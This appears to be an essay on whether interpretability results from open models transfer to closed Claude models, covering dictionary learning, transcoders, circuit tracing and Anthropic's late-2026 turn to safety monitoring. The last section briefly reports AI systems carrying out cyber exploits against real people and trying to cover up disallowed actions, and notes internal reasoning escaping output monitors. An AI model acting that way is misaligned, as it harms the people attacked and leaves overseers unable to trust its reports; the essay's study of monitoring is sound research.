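The probabilities in this example are invented, since nobody has measured them. Suppose a reader gives a rate claim about Sonnet a 0.70 chance of being true, and expects a well-matched test on an open model to succeed with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.5 if it is false. The second figure is high because a claim can be true of Gemma but false of Sonnet, and because a lenient test can succeed by accident. A success raises the probability of the claim to $0.63 / (0.63 + 0.15) = 0.81$, and a failure lowers it to $0.07 / (0.07 + 0.15) = 0.32$.

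For a claim that depends on scale, the chance of replication on a small model might be 0.5 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. A failure then lowers the claim's probability only from 0.7 to $0.35 / (0.35 + 0.21) = 0.63$. These figures are invented, as are those in the table's other two rows, which cover a rare concept that a narrow dictionary would probably miss anyway and a claim about what dictionary training recovers in general.

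| Claim, with a starting probability of 0.70 | Chance of open success if true | If false | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of a latent for a rare concept | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Rate | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| Scale trend | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Uniqueness | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.14 |

A successful test supports the rate claim and the scale claim about equally, but a failed test counts more against the rate claim. In this example, a failure is five times as likely if the rate claim is false as if it is true, but only 1.4 times as likely if the scale claim is false as if it is true.

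Finding the cause of a mismatch changes these inputs. If the measure also gives positive results on random networks, the chance of a successful replication might be 0.9 whether or not the claim is true, so a success would leave the probability that the claim is true at 0.70.

Counting papers can also mislead, because their results may not be independent. Three independent failures would lower the probability of the rate claim from 0.70 to 0.02. But if three teams all used the same Gemma Scope dictionary, their results all depend on its width, layer and training text. If one of those caused the first failure, the other two add no evidence, and the probability should stay at 0.32, the value after one failure.

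### Tests on both kinds of model

Better estimates of these chances require running the same test on an open and a closed model. Gao and colleagues did this with GPT-2 small and GPT-4. The number of tokens a dictionary needed to converge grew with its width $n$, as $n^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4. At those rates, a dictionary a thousand times as wide needs 63 times as many tokens on GPT-2 small and 89 times as many on GPT-4. On both models, the best single latent also predicted the answers to their classification tasks better than the best single coordinate of the residual stream. Both patterns held in a small open model from 2019 and a far larger closed one, although the team studied layers at slightly different relative depths.

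Interpretability carried over less well from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Gao and colleagues found that a large fraction of randomly chosen activations did not yet fit a single meaning, "especially in GPT-4". Someone who had only the GPT-2 dictionaries would have been too optimistic about GPT-4, so open-model results can make a closed model look better than it is, as well as worse.

Setting one latent to zero at layer 8 of GPT-2 small effectively changed 10% to 14% of the token scores, compared with about 60% for one coordinate of the residual stream. This supports the idea that latents have specific effects on output, but it is evidence about GPT-4 only by analogy.

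Trends within families of open models can partly substitute for paired tests, though they can depend on how you count. For example, larger Gemma 3 models need more neurons than smaller ones, but a smaller share of their total.

Researchers can now extend such comparisons to larger models. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing feature dictionaries, lists some for Olmo 3 32B, Gemma 4 and OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, and its November 2025 update mentions Llama 3.3 70B. According to Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an investor's interview with Eric Ho of Goodfire, sparse autoencoders work even on models with 671 billion parameters. These dictionaries let researchers test findings on models large enough that a failure is harder to attribute to model size. Most tests so far have used much smaller models.

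Anthropic has also supported the use of its method on open models. Its *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced a public library for drawing attribution graphs. The library's developers had already used it to study multi-step reasoning and multilingual representations in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. That August, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode reviewed the results in a joint post and reported that open replications had reproduced many of the findings from the Haiku study. For example, when Gemma completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, latents for Texas activated before latents for saying "Austin". The graph also contained direct paths from Dallas to Austin.

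The mechanisms in small models were often less "exciting" than those in Haiku. Small models may do less, but poor reconstruction may also have hidden some mechanisms. In many graphs, the transcoders' errors contained so much of the computation that the researchers couldn't trace the important steps. Cross-layer transcoders did better than single-layer ones on both GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, but adding skip connections to single-layer transcoders gave some gain on Llama and no significant gain on GPT-2. A result that varies this much between small open models is a poor guide to Haiku, whether it is positive or negative.

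Work on open models has also exposed a problem that transcoders probably have on closed models. Earlier research found evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. The graphs for addition instead contain separate latents for particular combinations of inputs and show no such structure. Lindsey and colleagues conclude in the joint post that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures, because training rewards them for preserving information but not its geometry.

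Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* supports the same conclusion. The company trained its own cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 and studied how the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Some latents promoted larger numbers only when the starting year ended close to 11. One promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. Goodfire considers this a successful replication of the method, but its account differs from an earlier account of the same behaviour in GPT-2. A graph for Haiku could likewise help predict the effect of an intervention and still be only one of several possible descriptions.

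Anthropic has released open versions of its newer methods more quickly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. The descriptions became more informative during training on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic released the code and trained versions for popular open models, so outsiders can look for the errors the method tends to make, even though they can't check a description of Opus. In October 2026, Anthropic did the same with the J++ lens, a way of reading out the concepts represented at a model's intermediate layers, and provided a demonstration on the open model Qwen3.6-27B. If Sonnet's dictionaries had come with a counterpart for an open model, trained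 in the same way, the training recipe could be ruled out as an explanation for most of the mismatches.

### Whether frontier models are too different

Open-model results may apply to closed models because both kinds are mostly transformers trained to predict similar text, so they face similar problems and may well learn similar solutions. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in open models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The attention heads in a circuit could change, but its algorithm stayed the same, and similar algorithms appeared in models of different sizes.

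Anthropic's experience also supports this view. Dictionary learning had worked on a one-layer transformer, but Templeton and colleagues considered it an open question whether large models might work so differently that the method would fail on them. It then produced interpretable latents in Sonnet. They add that it also works on Sonnet's base model, so the difference between base and chat models is unlikely to explain a complete failure elsewhere.

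The opposing view is that frontier models differ in size and in other ways that matter for interpretation. Cammarata reports that almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image model, were easy to interpret, but that 99% to 100% were after architectural improvements that left model size and training data unchanged. Versions spanning a 300-fold range of sizes were all broadly interpretable, though the smaller ones had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. If language models behave similarly, an undisclosed architectural choice in Claude could matter more than its size. However, Cammarata also reports similar results for neurons in language models with up to trillions of parameters, such as the open model Kimi K3, which makes it less likely that interpretability changes sharply at the frontier.

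Differences in capability are a stronger reason for caution, because a mechanism for planning or silent reasoning can't appear in a model that does neither. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This limits what researchers can learn about current Claude models from Gemma, but also from Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3. For some questions about current Claude models, results from a capable open model from 2026 may be a better guide than Anthropic's own results from 2024.

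The evidence supports relying on open models for claims about how dictionaries behave, such as the effects of width, sparsity and seeds. These effects have transferred reasonably well between very different models, even if the constants change. The case for relying on open models is weaker for claims about particular mechanisms, especially those behind abilities that small models lack.

### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

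On December 3, 2026, Lindsey explained why Anthropic's interpretability team had turned from full decomposition to nearer-term safety work and to describing model cognition at other levels of abstraction. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, and translating internal activity into text looks more feasible. Anthropic now uses such translation tools as the basis for monitors it runs in production, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

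Much of the motivation comes from newer models. As they do more of their reasoning internally, monitors that read only their output and written reasoning may miss more problems. Claude and other systems have also carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Investigators then want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time, and they need a quick answer to that question more than a full inventory of components. Google DeepMind's team had announced a comparable change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a pivot from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems directly.

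The update is mainly evidence against the hope of a complete list of a model's units. A team with full access to Claude found that goal difficult, so the difficulty can't be blamed on a small subject model or missing access, as a failure on Gemma might be. The update is much weaker evidence about whether individual latents exist or how many are interpretable, because urgent safety work could have justified the change even if decomposition had been going well. It also makes Anthropic less likely to repeat its 2024 measurements on newer Claude models, so researchers working with open models will probably have to do any further tests of those claims.
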